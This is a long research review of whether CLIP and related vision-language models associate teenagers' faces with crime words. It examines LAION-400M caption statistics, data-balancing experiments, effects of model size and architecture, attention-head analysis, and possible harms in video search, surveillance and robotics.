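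GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023. Developers of later chatbots add training that suppresses the crudest outputs, but Wolfe told the university that the underlying biases can still affect answers less visibly. Somewhat newer models have related problems. Princeton CITP's *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias* reports that models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 often portrayed Black girls as older and more culpable than White girls. The study compared girls of different races, so it doesn't show whether the models associate teenagers in general with crime.

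None of these models processes pictures the way CLIP does. Wolfe and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2021 test as evidence that CLIP associates criminality with images of adolescents, although OpenAI published no crime-label rate for adolescents. If captions resemble other web text, CLIP's text encoder may have learned a similar link between words for teenagers and words for crime. Training draws photographs of teenagers toward captions with the word "teenager", so the photographs could then also end up closer to "criminal", even if few captions of teenagers mention crime. This indirect route is plausible but untested.

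### Who appears with crime words in LAION-400M?

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* contains the best evidence on captions. The researchers used an object detector to find people in the dataset's images and kept everyone at least 30 pixels wide and high, which left 199,931,986 people in about 108 million images. Three multimodal language models labelled samples of these people by apparent gender and race. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the labels the models agreed on and used them to label everyone else.

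The gender classifier correctly labelled 97.2% of a test set and the race classifier 87.4%. Race is hard to judge from a photograph. When two people labelled 648 of the images by hand, the classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

To study crime, the researchers collected all images whose captions contained at least one of 63 crime words, including "burglar", "arrest" and "suspect". For each group $g$, they calculated

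$$\Delta_g = \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ among images with crime words}}{\text{share of } g \text{ among all images}} - 1$$

The analysis excluded images in which the gender or race was mixed or unclear. For men, $\Delta$ was 0.57, so men appeared with crime words 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict. For example, if half of the images in the comparison showed men, men would account for 78.5% of those with crime words.

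The differences by race were larger still. They don't match the crime-label rates in OpenAI's test:

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word, LAION-400M (%) | Crime-label rate in OpenAI's test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206 | 19.7 |
| Black | +51 | 16.4 |
| Southeast Asian | +20 | 4.4 |
| Latino | +19 | 10.8 |
| South Asian ("Indian" in FairFace) | +13 | 24.4 |
| White | −22 | 24.9 |
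| East Asian | −22 | 1.3 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is close to zero. White people appeared with crime words less often than expected, but White faces had the highest crime-label rate in OpenAI's test. OpenAI trained CLIP on different data, which may account for some of the mismatch. The weak "White" labels in OpenAI's list probably account for more of it. Either way, counting crime words in LAION-400M would not have predicted the race results of the 2021 test, and the same may be true of the age results.

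Similarity scores fit the captions better than forced choices do, so they are a better place to look for the captions' influence. Middle Eastern people have by far the largest excess in the caption count, and Hamidieh and colleagues found by far the strongest link between any race and crime word in OpenCLIP for Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist".

The count has some weaknesses. A caption describes a whole picture, so a crime word may refer to a victim, a lawyer, or an event that the person in the photograph is discussing. Some of the 63 words are also ambiguous. "Battery" is a crime in American law, but online it usually means a power source. "Assassin" and "hacker" often refer to characters in games and films, who may well be men. Removing such words could raise or lower the 57%.

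Crime is also seldom visible in the pictures. The researchers used a newer model, InternVL3, to describe every detected person, and only about 0.1% to 0.3% of the descriptions contained a crime word. InternVL3's developers had trained it to be inoffensive, so it may have left out such words. Still, the link between people and crime in LAION-400M probably comes mostly from the text that websites put next to pictures.

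### Do captions predict what the model learns?

The same study tested whether the words that accompany men and women in LAION-400M predict the gender bias of CLIP models trained on it. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers took the images whose caption contained the word and which showed only women or only men. With $F_c$ images of women and $M_c$ of men for category $c$, the share of women is

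$$r(c) = \frac{F_c}{F_c + M_c}$$

They then measured the model's bias for the same word, $d(c)$, as the standardised difference between the word's similarity with women's pictures and with men's. Finally, they fitted a straight line through all the categories:

$$\hat{d}(c) = a + b\,r(c)$$

The usual measure of how well such a line fits is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \left(d(c) - \hat{d}(c)\right)^2}{\sum_c \left(d(c) - \bar{d}\right)^2}$$

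where $\bar{d}$ is the average bias over all categories. $R^2$ is 1 if the line predicts every word's bias exactly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average every time. For one CLIP model, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which pictures represented men and women, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. Results were similar for 12 CLIP models. Curved lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points.

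The researchers summarise this by saying that captions predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP. This figure is $R^2$, which measures how well the captions explain differences in bias between words, not how much of the bias comes from the data. If training doubled the bias of every word, or moved every word the same distance towards men, $R^2$ would stay the same, although the model would be more biased than its data. The unexplained part may also come from the data, for example through words that often occur together.

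The correlation could also arise partly because CLIP influenced the data. The makers of LAION-400M used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the collection, keeping pairs in which it scored the picture and the text as similar. If OpenAI's model already matched men's faces more closely with a given word, more pictures of men with that word would have passed the filter. Even so, the correlation is strong enough over thousands of words that CLIP very likely picks up much of its gender bias from captions.

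The fit is weaker for crime words, where the captions predict the direction of the model's bias quite well but not its size. The researchers compared 59 crime words and found that all but one, "felony", leaned towards men in both the captions and the model. But words that leaned further towards men in the captions were only slightly more likely to do so in the model. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words. Another reason may be that nearly all the words lean the same way, which leaves little variation to explain.

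The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures of people who weren't White had the words under study in their captions. A study of teenagers could have the same problem, because teenagers are a fairly narrow age group and only a small fraction of their pictures will have any particular crime word in the caption.

### A circle that makes people look guilty

Counting words can miss cues in the pictures. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* offers an example in which rare images may have taught CLIP a link with crime. Its researchers took 1,352 pictures of people cropped from ordinary photographs and 1,000 artificial faces, and classified each picture with and without a red circle drawn on it. These are the shares that got a crime label:

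| Model | Photographs, no circle (%) | Photographs, circle (%) | Artificial faces, no circle (%) | Artificial faces, circle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 28.6 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 67.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 22.9 | 46.9 | 14.8 | 29.5 |
| RN50x16 | 43.0 | 46.9 | 52.9 | 47.7 |

RN50x16, a CLIP model with an older type of image encoder, gave artificial faces crime labels less often when there was a circle.

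Each person appears both with and without the circle, so differences in age, clothing or expression can't explain the change. With ViT-L/14, most of the photographs that gained a crime label seem to have had flattering labels, such as "honest man", without the circle. Flattering labels fell from 25.0% to 2.7%, while neutral labels such as "man" fell only from 46.5% to 43.1%.

The researchers suspected that CLIP had learned this from pictures with markings drawn on them, such as police footage, so they searched Flickr photographs that overlap with its training data. They trained a classifier to find marked pictures, ran it on 6 million images and checked the 10,000 most likely ones by hand. Only 70 had markings, about 0.001% of the images searched. One had a caption about a man carrying a gun, and another showed a pirate ship.

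This confirms that CLIP saw some marked pictures, but not that they were related to crime. Flickr is also a poor place to look for police footage, which is more common on news sites, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess. If it is right, a few distinctive pictures can create a strong association. Police mugshots could have a similar effect. CLIP might associate a plain background, harsh lighting and a blank expression with "criminal" at any age, and a blank-faced school portrait shares some of these features. CLIP could then link some teenagers' pictures with crime even if no caption mentioned teenage crime.

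### What happens when the data change?

Training the same model on altered data can prove that data cause its bias, which correlations can't do. In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models on web images, some on the original data and some on a version from which they had removed the correlation between gender and occupation.

They balanced the data by dropping about 10% of the examples. Let $s$ be 1 if a pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, $y$ be 1 if it involves a particular occupation, and $\pi$ be the desired share of women. The method gives each pair a probability $q$ of staying in the data, chosen so that

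$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(s-\pi)\,y\right]\right| \le \epsilon$$

for a small $\epsilon$. If the left side is zero, women make up the share $\pi$ of the remaining examples for that occupation. The same method could balance age and crime, with $s$ marking teenagers and $y$ marking a crime word.

Balancing the data reduced the association between gender and occupation. Swapping the data partway through training also reduced it, in proportion to how long the model trained on the balanced version, whether that version came first or last. Models trained for longer on the original data became more biased. These results are what we would expect if a model gradually absorbs associations from its data. The balanced models could still tell men from women about as well as before, so losing the ability to recognise gender doesn't explain the drop in bias.

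Much of the bias remained, however. In a further experiment, the researchers trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples. They showed each model a random picture of a man and a random picture of a woman, and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the gap between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Test pictures | Original data (percentage points) | Balanced data (percentage points) |
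|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, a gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. With balanced data, it still did so about 65% of the time. Balancing reduced the largest gap by 12% to 28%, depending on the pictures.

Balanced data can still contain indirect links, so the remaining bias doesn't have to come from the model's design. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that even if men and women appear equally often with the word "pilot", a cockpit looks like machinery, which may appear more often with men in other pictures. The researchers tried to remove such links by also balancing gender against related objects such as computers and briefcases. This worked less well for associations with occupations than balancing occupations alone, probably because the method couldn't satisfy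 so many conditions at once. Their software also inferred gender and occupation from the pictures and text, and its mistakes would leave some of the original correlation in place.

The experiment is strong evidence that captions cause some of CLIP's social associations. It can't show how much of the bias comes from the data and how much from the model, and it didn't test age or crime. If captions do link teenagers with crime, a model trained on them would probably learn the link. Removing captions that mention both would probably weaken the link but not eliminate it.

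### The count that would settle it

For models trained on LAION-400M, researchers could use the existing 200 million person labels and add an age label to each. They could then compare how often crime words appear in the captions of pictures that show only teenagers and of pictures that show only adults:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{crime word} \mid \text{only teenagers})}{P(\text{crime word} \mid \text{only adults})}$$

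If $R$ were well above 1, the captions would link teenagers with crime more than they link adults with it. If $R$ were 1 or less, the simplest version of the inheritance account would be wrong for this dataset.

The count could easily contradict what the news studies suggest. Suppose 4 million pictures show only teenagers and 8,000 of them have a crime word in the caption, while 60 million show only adults and 180,000 of them have one. The rates are 0.2% and 0.3%, so $R$ is about 0.67. This could happen even if newspapers greatly exaggerate youth crime, because CLIP also learns from the huge numbers of school photographs, sports pictures and clothing advertisements on the web that show teenagers.

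Boys and girls would need separate counts, because crime words appear much more often with men. The researchers would also have to read a sample of the captions to see how many teenagers were suspects, how many were victims and how many had nothing to do with the crime. The main difficulty would be labelling age. Age bands are hard to tell apart even on FairFace's clear, cropped faces, and many people in LAION-400M's images appear small or are partly hidden. Labelling errors would mix young adults into the teenage group and push $R$ towards 1.

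Using the captions alone would be quicker. Hamidieh and colleagues did this for occupations, as a proof of concept, by counting LAION-400M captions that contained both a job title and a gendered pronoun. Of 18,742 such captions with "nurse", 69% had a female pronoun. One could likewise count captions that contain both a crime word and "teenager" or "17-year-old". But writers mention age when it seems relevant, as it often does in crime reports, and may leave it out of a caption for a school football match. Such a count would therefore probably overstate the link.

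If $R$ turns out to be high, the next step would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training captions link teenagers with crime, and compare how closely each matches teenage faces with crime words. That would show whether captions cause the association in OpenCLIP models. Only OpenAI has the data to do the count for the CLIP model in the 2021 test.

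## Do model size, architecture and the training objective matter?

The size of the image encoder seems to matter, but its effect depends on the training data. There is much less evidence about the training objective. None of the studies that compare designs reports crime-label rates by age, so they provide only indirect evidence about teenagers.

Most researchers can't afford to train models of this size, so they download existing ones and look for pairs that differ in as few ways as possible. OpenCLIP is useful for this because it offers the same architectures trained on both LAION-400M and LAION-2B.

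### Five times as much data

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 OpenCLIP models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people pictured were paid volunteers who identified their own race and gender from a short list. They all wear the same grey T-shirt, and the researchers used only pictures with a neutral expression. The label set had OpenAI's three crime-related labels, OpenAI's four non-human labels and "human being", but no labels for race, gender or age.

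Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M cut "criminal" predictions by 33% on average in the smaller ViT-B models, but raised them by 37.5% in ViT-L/14. Predictions for Black men fell by 20% in the smaller models and rose by 65% in the larger one, while those for Latino men fell by 47% in the smaller models and rose by 69% in the larger one. The 2023 paper *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* had reported that "criminal" labels for Black people increased with more data. The newer results suggest that the effect of more data depends on the encoder.

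The rates also differed a great deal by race:

| Group | "Criminal", ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M (%) | "Criminal", ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 66 | 77 |
| Latino | 52 | 71 |
| White | 37 | 61 |
| Asian | 24 | 28 |

These rates are several times higher than the 13% to 15% implied by OpenAI's test. One likely reason is that "human being" was the only harmless label, and people seldom caption a portrait that way. The model may also match the portraits to mugshots, because everyone in them has a blank expression and wears the same plain clothing.

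White faces had the highest crime-label rate in OpenAI's 2021 test but ranked third here. This test had no race labels, so the lower ranking fits the idea that weak "White" labels raised the rate for White faces in 2021. The evidence is only suggestive because the two tests used different photographs and models. White faces may also have ranked lower here because "human being" matches them especially well, as "person" did in Wolfe and Caliskan's research.

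Birhane and colleagues write that other choices of labels, prompt wording or model could allow "trivially flipping the results to favor another narrative". They defend their result by noting that they used the default option at every step. That is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the result would hold with a different label set.

The 14 models also allow few independent comparisons. Only three designs had both a LAION-400M and a LAION-2B version, and several of the models appear to be copies saved at successive stages of the same training run. The result for ViT-L/14 therefore comes from one training run with LAION-2B and apparently one with LAION-400M. Judging by the models' file names, the LAION-2B run was also longer, with about 32 billion examples compared with about 13 billion. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that longer training increased the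 bias linking gender and occupation, so the longer run may explain part of the change.

Comparing patch sizes gives clearer evidence about design, because ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have almost the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns). ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into 196 patches, while ViT-B/32 cuts it into 49 larger ones. The direction of the effect of patch size depended on the training data. Among models trained on LAION-400M, those with larger patches labelled most groups "criminal" more often, and with ViT-B/32 the rate for Black men was close to 100%. Among models trained on LAION-2B, those with larger patches labelled women "criminal" less often.

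### Does the source of the data matter most?

Al Sahili and colleagues compared three factors: the size of the encoder, the amount of training data, and whether the data came from OpenAI or LAION. They conclude that the source matters most. They published results for six models on FairFace and on PATA, a collection of 4,934 photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene. The race skew below is their Max Skew for crime labels, averaged over all pairs of races:

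| Model and training data | Crime-label rate, FairFace (%) | Race skew, FairFace | Crime-label rate, PATA (%) | Race skew, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's 400M | 8 | 1.81 | 3 | 3.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's 400M | 13 | 5.28 | 5 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 6 | 1.64 | 8 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 5 | 1.30 | 7 | 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 3 | 2.76 | 8 | 2.18 |
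| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 3 | 4.02 | 7 | 4.64 |

The figures for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on FairFace are close to those implied by OpenAI's 2021 results, which are 13% to 15% and a race skew of about 4.5. This is the closest thing to a replication of the overall result, though not of the age gap.

The paper's text doesn't always match this table. Al Sahili and colleagues write that OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B had the highest crime-label rate and the largest race skew. In the table, that model tied for the lowest crime-label rate on FairFace, 3%, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had the highest rate and the largest race skew. On PATA, the OpenCLIP model had the largest race skew but not the highest crime-label rate.

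When OpenCLIP's training data grew, race skew for crime labels rose in three of the four comparisons, but fell from 1.64 to 1.30 for ViT-B/32 on FairFace. The crime-label rate did not rise in any of the four. The paper nevertheless states that every measure of bias got worse with more data.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the source of the data affects bias. According to its abstract, replacing OpenAI's data with LAION reduces gender bias and increases racial bias, but its results section describes OpenCLIP as the more gender-biased family. For crime labels, the table mostly shows the reverse of the abstract. With 400 million training pairs, OpenCLIP had more gender skew than CLIP in three of four comparisons and less race skew in three of four. Another table, of differences between models, repeats some of CLIP's figures in the rows for OpenCLIP, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

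One can test the claim about source by calculating how much each factor typically changed the results. If a measure goes from $x_i$ to $y_i$ in comparison $i$, the typical factor over $n$ comparisons is

$$F = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\ln\frac{y_i}{x_i}\right|\right)$$

A value of 2 means that the measure typically doubled or halved. Applied to the published figures for crime labels, this gives:

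| What changed | Crime-label rate | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source (4 comparisons) | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Encoder size (6 comparisons) | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Amount of data (4 comparisons) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Source mattered most for the crime-label rate and gender skew, but encoder size mattered most for race skew. In all four OpenCLIP comparisons, the larger encoder had more race skew than the smaller one trained on the same data.

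With only six models, the order in this table could easily change. "Encoder size" also covers several differences. ViT-L/14 has more parameters and smaller patches than ViT-B/32, and in this study it received pictures 336 pixels wide instead of 224. The results also depended on the test photographs, as they had in the study by Ramos and colleagues. In OpenAI's CLIP, the larger encoder nearly tripled race skew on FairFace but more than halved it on PATA.

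### A comparison of 131 models

Ghate and colleagues had enough models to look at many designs at once. Their 131 CLIP models came from 26 training datasets and 55 architectures, with between about 100 million and 5 billion parameters. They ran 26 association tests on each and fitted a regression to the 3,406 results. In simplified form, it was

$$d = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(\text{parameters}) + \beta_2(\text{architecture}) + \beta_3(\text{dataset}) + \beta_4\log(\text{dataset size}) + \text{error}$$

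Here $d$ is the standardised difference between two groups in their association with pleasant and unpleasant things. In the full version, the baseline and the effects of model size and dataset size can also vary between kinds of test.

Only the dataset had a statistically significant effect. Ghate and colleagues compared each dataset with CC12M, 12 million image-text pairs whose makers removed offensive content and replaced people's names with a neutral marker. Models trained on OpenAI's data scored 0.351 higher than those trained on CC12M, and models trained on LAION scored 0.333 higher. The highest coefficient, 0.608, was for DFN, whose makers used a neural network to select pairs that would make models more accurate.

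This supports the view that data matter more than architecture, but it doesn't support a large difference between OpenAI's data and LAION, because their coefficients are almost equal. The notable gaps are between the small, cleaned CC12M and all the other datasets, and between DFN and the other large collections.

The result may not apply to age. The regression pools all 26 tests, and about eight of them compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A higher score on those eight mainly shows that a model has learned that people like flowers and dislike weapons. Models that scored higher on them also tended to be more accurate. Models trained on carefully filtered datasets may therefore score as more "biased" partly because they are better models.

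The age tests also showed bias in opposite directions depending on whether words or photographs represented the groups, so their overall mean was only 0.007. A dataset that strengthened both biases could appear to have no effect on age bias.

The finding about architecture is also limited. All 131 models use a contrastive objective, and all but 17 have transformer image encoders, so the study provides little evidence about radically different designs. Some datasets appear with only one training method, so the regression can't fully separate the dataset's effect from the method's. Merged2B, for example, belongs to the EVA-CLIP project, whose models start from encoders the team had already trained in another way.

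### Why "data or design" is not a clean choice

In Al Sahili and colleagues' results, the effect of more training data differed between encoders, so the contributions of data and size can't simply be added. Moving to LAION-2B changed race skew on FairFace by −0.34 in ViT-B/32 and by +1.26 in the larger ViT-L/14. On PATA, the changes were +0.65 and +2.46. The change in the larger encoder was therefore about 1.6 higher on FairFace and 1.8 higher on PATA.

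Birhane and colleagues found a similar pattern for Black and Latino men, possibly because a larger encoder can learn weaker patterns in the data that a smaller one has no room for. But both studies probably used the same downloaded models, so their similar findings don't show that newly trained models would behave the same way. Their results also differ on how often ViT-L/14 gives crime labels. With LAION-2B, "criminal" predictions rose by more than a third on the Chicago portraits, while the crime-label rate stayed at 3% on FairFace and fell from 8% to 7% on PATA.

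LAION also depends on CLIP's design, because its makers filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP. They required an image-text similarity of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B, so LAION-2B is both larger and more loosely filtered.

Even a small association in the filter could change the training data. In a hypothetical example, the similarity scores that OpenAI's CLIP gives to pictures of adults with crime captions are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A filter with a cutoff of 0.3 would keep about 15.9% of these pairs. If CLIP scored such pairs 0.005 higher when the picture showed a teenager, the filter would keep 18.4% of the pairs showing teenagers. The filtered data would contain 16% more crime captions for teenagers than an unbiased filter would have left. A model trained on that data could learn an association that came partly from OpenAI's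 CLIP.

*Who's in and who's out?* repeated this kind of filtering on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, another web collection, and kept the 30% with the highest similarity. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" passed more often when they mentioned women. Among pictures with a single face, those that software classified as young males passed less often than those it classified as young females. The filter may therefore remove many pictures of teenage boys, but the study didn't examine crime words.

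### What could the contrastive objective add?

In theory, a contrastive model that learned its data perfectly would copy the associations in them without making them stronger. The best possible guess about which caption belongs to a picture depends on how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. A standard result in the theory of contrastive learning is that the ideal score for picture $i$ and text $t$ is

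$$s(i,t) = \tau\left[\ln\frac{p(i,t)}{p(i)\,p(t)} + c\right]$$

where $p(i,t)$ is the probability of the pair in the training data, $p(i)$ and $p(t)$ are the probabilities of the picture and the text separately, $\tau$ is the temperature and $c$ is a constant. Dividing by $p(t)$ means that a phrase gains nothing from merely being common.

Suppose a crime caption accompanied pictures of teenagers twice as often as pictures of adults. With CLIP's temperature at its limit of 0.01, the ideal model would score that caption about 0.007 (0.01 × ln 2) higher for teenagers. The odds of the crime caption against a label that fits both groups equally well would then be twice as high for teenagers as for adults, matching the ratio in the data.

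Real models fall short of this ideal in ways that could strengthen some associations:

- An embedding has only a few hundred numbers, so it can't store every combination of face and phrase separately. Training favours whatever lowers the average loss, which means that common pairings get the most accurate scores and rare ones borrow from their neighbours. Pictures of teenage boys could pick up an association with crime from pictures of young men.
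- Some phrases may lie fairly close to pictures of almost anyone. If "suspicious person" were such a phrase, it would win most often for faces that lacked a good label of their own, as many young faces did in OpenAI's original run.
- CLIP often treats a picture or phrase as a loose collection of concepts and ignores how they relate to one another. Earlier research, which Birhane and colleagues cite, found that such models can also fill in a concept that seems to be missing. They mention both habits as possible influences on their own results but didn't test either.

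Counting only the top label can exaggerate a difference even if the model is ideal. Suppose the training data favour "criminal" over "man" by 55 to 45 for one type of face, and the reverse for another. If all faces of the same type got the same scores, CLIP would label every face of the first type "criminal" and none of the second, turning a difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100. Actual faces vary, so the effect would be smaller, but a different training objective wouldn't remove it.

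None of the studies described here isolates the effect of CLIP's objective on crime labels. That would require training models on the same data with different objectives, then testing them on the same labels and faces.

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the effect of the training objective. It compares CLIP with BLIP-2, which is also trained to write captions and judge whether a text matches a picture. CLIP's ViT-B/32 gave harmful labels, mostly animals, to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. BLIP-2 also gave more harmful labels to younger adults, the reverse of CLIP's age pattern. The objective may not be responsible for these differences, because the two models also differ in data and architecture.

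The same study found no consistent relationship between the size of CLIP's encoder and how often it gave harmful labels, but larger encoders gave those labels with more confidence. A program that ignores low-confidence labels would therefore filter out fewer of the larger encoders' mistakes.

Studies of models that learn only from images offer better control over the data. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) compared five networks trained on ImageNet-21k with different objectives. Some had opposite racial biases. All five associated young people more than old people with pleasant pictures, with effect sizes from 0.11 to 0.99. The objective thus seems to have changed the strength of this age association but not its direction.

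Brinkmann and colleagues also found that the same change in training data had different effects under different training objectives. They added edited pictures with the gender of the people swapped and trained two kinds of network from scratch. Gender bias fell from 1.25 to 1.04 in a contrastive network but rose from 0.50 to 0.55 in one that learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

This contrastive network learned to match altered copies of the same picture, without captions, so it could not have learned which faces go with the word "criminal". The experiment shows that the training objective can affect social associations, but it does not show that CLIP's objective strengthens the association between faces and crime.

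### Age bias was hard to locate inside the model

If a few parts of the encoder carried most of an association, developers might be able to switch them off. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for such parts in an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. Its image encoder has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head is a small unit that combines information from different patches of the picture. The final embedding of picture $I$ is a sum,

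$$M(I) = \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h}(I) + \text{other parts}$$

where $c_{l,h}(I)$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. This makes it possible to study each head separately. The researchers looked for heads whose contributions pointed towards words for a gender or an age group. They then replaced each suspected head's contribution with its average over all the pictures, which removes what the head says about any particular picture.

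The test used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. The researchers measured bias with Cramér's $V$, which is 0 if the model's predictions for an occupation don't depend on the person's group and 1 if they depend on it as strongly as possible:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\left(\min(G,K)-1\right)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the predictions depart from independence, $N$ is the number of pictures, $G$ the number of groups and $K$ the number of predicted labels. The results, averaged over occupations with significant bias, were:

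| Bias | All heads active | Suspected heads neutralised | Random heads neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (4 heads) | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
| Age (3 heads) | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.226 |

Neutralising the four gender heads reduced average gender bias by only 5%, so most of the bias lay outside those heads. The effect was much larger for some occupations. The share of female doctors the model labelled "nurse" fell from 78.2% to 55.3%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the change.

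Neutralising the three age heads had almost no effect on average. Age bias was greatest for guards, whom the model recognised in 89.3% of pictures of young people and 44.8% of pictures of older people. $V$ for guards rose slightly after neutralisation, from 0.238 to 0.247. One of the three heads, in the last layer, also carried much of the gender bias.

Yasser and colleagues suggest that the model spreads age information over many components, but they note that their method may be worse at finding this information. They searched for the selection thresholds that reduced bias most, which gave the suspected heads an advantage over the randomly chosen ones. The age heads did little even with this advantage, which makes the weak result for age more convincing.

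The experiment doesn't show that the architecture causes bias, because a head can carry an association that it learned entirely from captions. The study also didn't test crime labels, so a link between young faces and "criminal" could be more concentrated than age bias in occupations.

### What the comparisons can say about minors

| Study | Ages in the test pictures | Results by age |
|---|---|---|
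| Birhane and colleagues | Not reported; paid volunteers, so probably almost all adults | None |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | All ages in FairFace; not reported for PATA | None |
| Ghate and colleagues | "Young" and "old" people | Pleasantness only |
| Hazirbas and colleagues | 18 and over | Harmful labels, mostly animals |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | "Young" and "old" people | Pleasantness only |
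| Yasser and colleagues | People in occupations, sorted into young, middle and older | Occupations only |

These studies give good reason not to assume that the 2021 age gap applies to other contrastive models. On the same FairFace portraits, the crime-label rate ranged from 3% to 13% across six models with the same training objective. An age gap could vary as much, or even reverse, as some race and gender gaps did.

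In a preliminary analysis, Birhane and colleagues found that "criminal" predictions correlated strongly with a face's width-to-height ratio and cheekbone prominence. Both change as children grow up, so CLIP might respond to the shape of a young face without having learned anything about youth and crime, though nobody has tested this.

Al Sahili and colleagues could probably provide the missing comparison without rerunning any models. The FairFace images they used include 1,181 teenagers, and they promise to release the raw outputs. Sorting the labels by age would show whether encoder size, the amount of data or its source changes the crime-label rate for teenagers. If a model gave 3% of the teenagers a crime label, that would be about 35 people, and the margin of error would be about one percentage point. That would be enough to detect a doubling of the rate, but not a small difference between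 models.

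## What harm could it do in use, and can it be reduced?

There seems to be no documented case of anyone stopping, searching or accusing a young person because CLIP or a similar model matched their picture with a crime word. In tests, researchers have found stereotyped output, mostly about race and gender. Whether a link between young faces and crime would harm anyone depends on what a product does with the model's scores.

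### Searching photographs and video

These associations could do harm most directly through search. When a guard at a shopping centre types "suspicious person" into a tool such as NVIDIA's video search, the tool ranks somebody first even if nobody has done anything wrong. If the model places young faces closer to that phrase, teenagers will appear near the top more often than expected from their share of visitors.

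The guard can easily dismiss a picture of a dustbin, but an ordinary picture of a teenager in a corridor is harder because nothing in it shows that the match is meaningless. The guard may assume that the software detected something. This harm is only a possibility so far, and nobody seems to have published the ages of the people such searches return.

### Surveillance tools without training data

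A shoplifting detector would normally need many labelled examples of shoplifting. With CLIP, the developer only has to type the labels, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that this may make surveillance tools easier to build. Radford and colleagues expected CLIP to mainly affect "bespoke, niche surveillance use cases" for which no specialised model exists. They thought it had little appeal for common tasks such as face recognition, where better tools were available.

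They also tested CLIP on 515 images from outdoor surveillance footage. It matched images to the correct description of the whole scene, out of at least six options, 91.8% of the time. When they added a description that was nearly right, such as one with the wrong colour for a car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP selected that description for 40.7% of the images. In a third test, CLIP did little better than chance at detecting whether a small detail was present, such as a person standing in the corner.

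These results suggest that a shoplifting detector built on CLIP would be unreliable. It would need to tell "a boy putting a drink in his bag" from "a boy putting a drink in his basket", which differ by one small detail of the kind CLIP failed to detect. If it can't distinguish these acts, it may respond to the person's appearance instead.

As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 people under 20 and 1,000 adults visit a shop, 1% of each group steals, and CLIP gives crime labels at the rates OpenAI reported in 2021. It would flag 180 of the young people and 120 of the adults. If the labels have nothing to do with stealing, about two of the 180 and one of the 120 would be thieves. Lowering the rate for young people to the adult rate would spare about 60 innocent young people, but about 119 innocent people in each group would still be flagged. Real footage could produce quite different rates, and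 OpenAI didn't test crime labels on its surveillance images.

### Robots that act on labels

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested what happens when a robot acts on CLIP's scores. They used a published program that controls a robot arm and relies on an unmodified copy of CLIP to match spoken-style commands to objects. In a simulation, they placed two blocks in front of the arm, each covered with a passport-style photograph from the Chicago Face Database, and the two people pictured always differed in race, gender or both. They ran 1.3 million trials using 62 commands, such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box".

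The robot chose blocks showing Black men about 10% more often for "criminal" than for "person", and blocks showing Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". Hundt and colleagues measured these rates relative to those for White men, so part of each increase could come from the robot choosing White men less often.

They say that how a robot should respond to such a command is an open research question, but suggest that it could stop and refuse to act, because a face contains no information about crime. They therefore count a trial as a success if the robot places no block. The robot succeeded in 33% of trials. A switched-off robot would succeed in all of them, and this program cannot refuse a command, so the 33% probably reflects failures to act more than good judgement.

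Researchers have documented this behaviour only in simulation, and they didn't compare ages. As in a photo search, there is no list of labels a developer could add "child" to.

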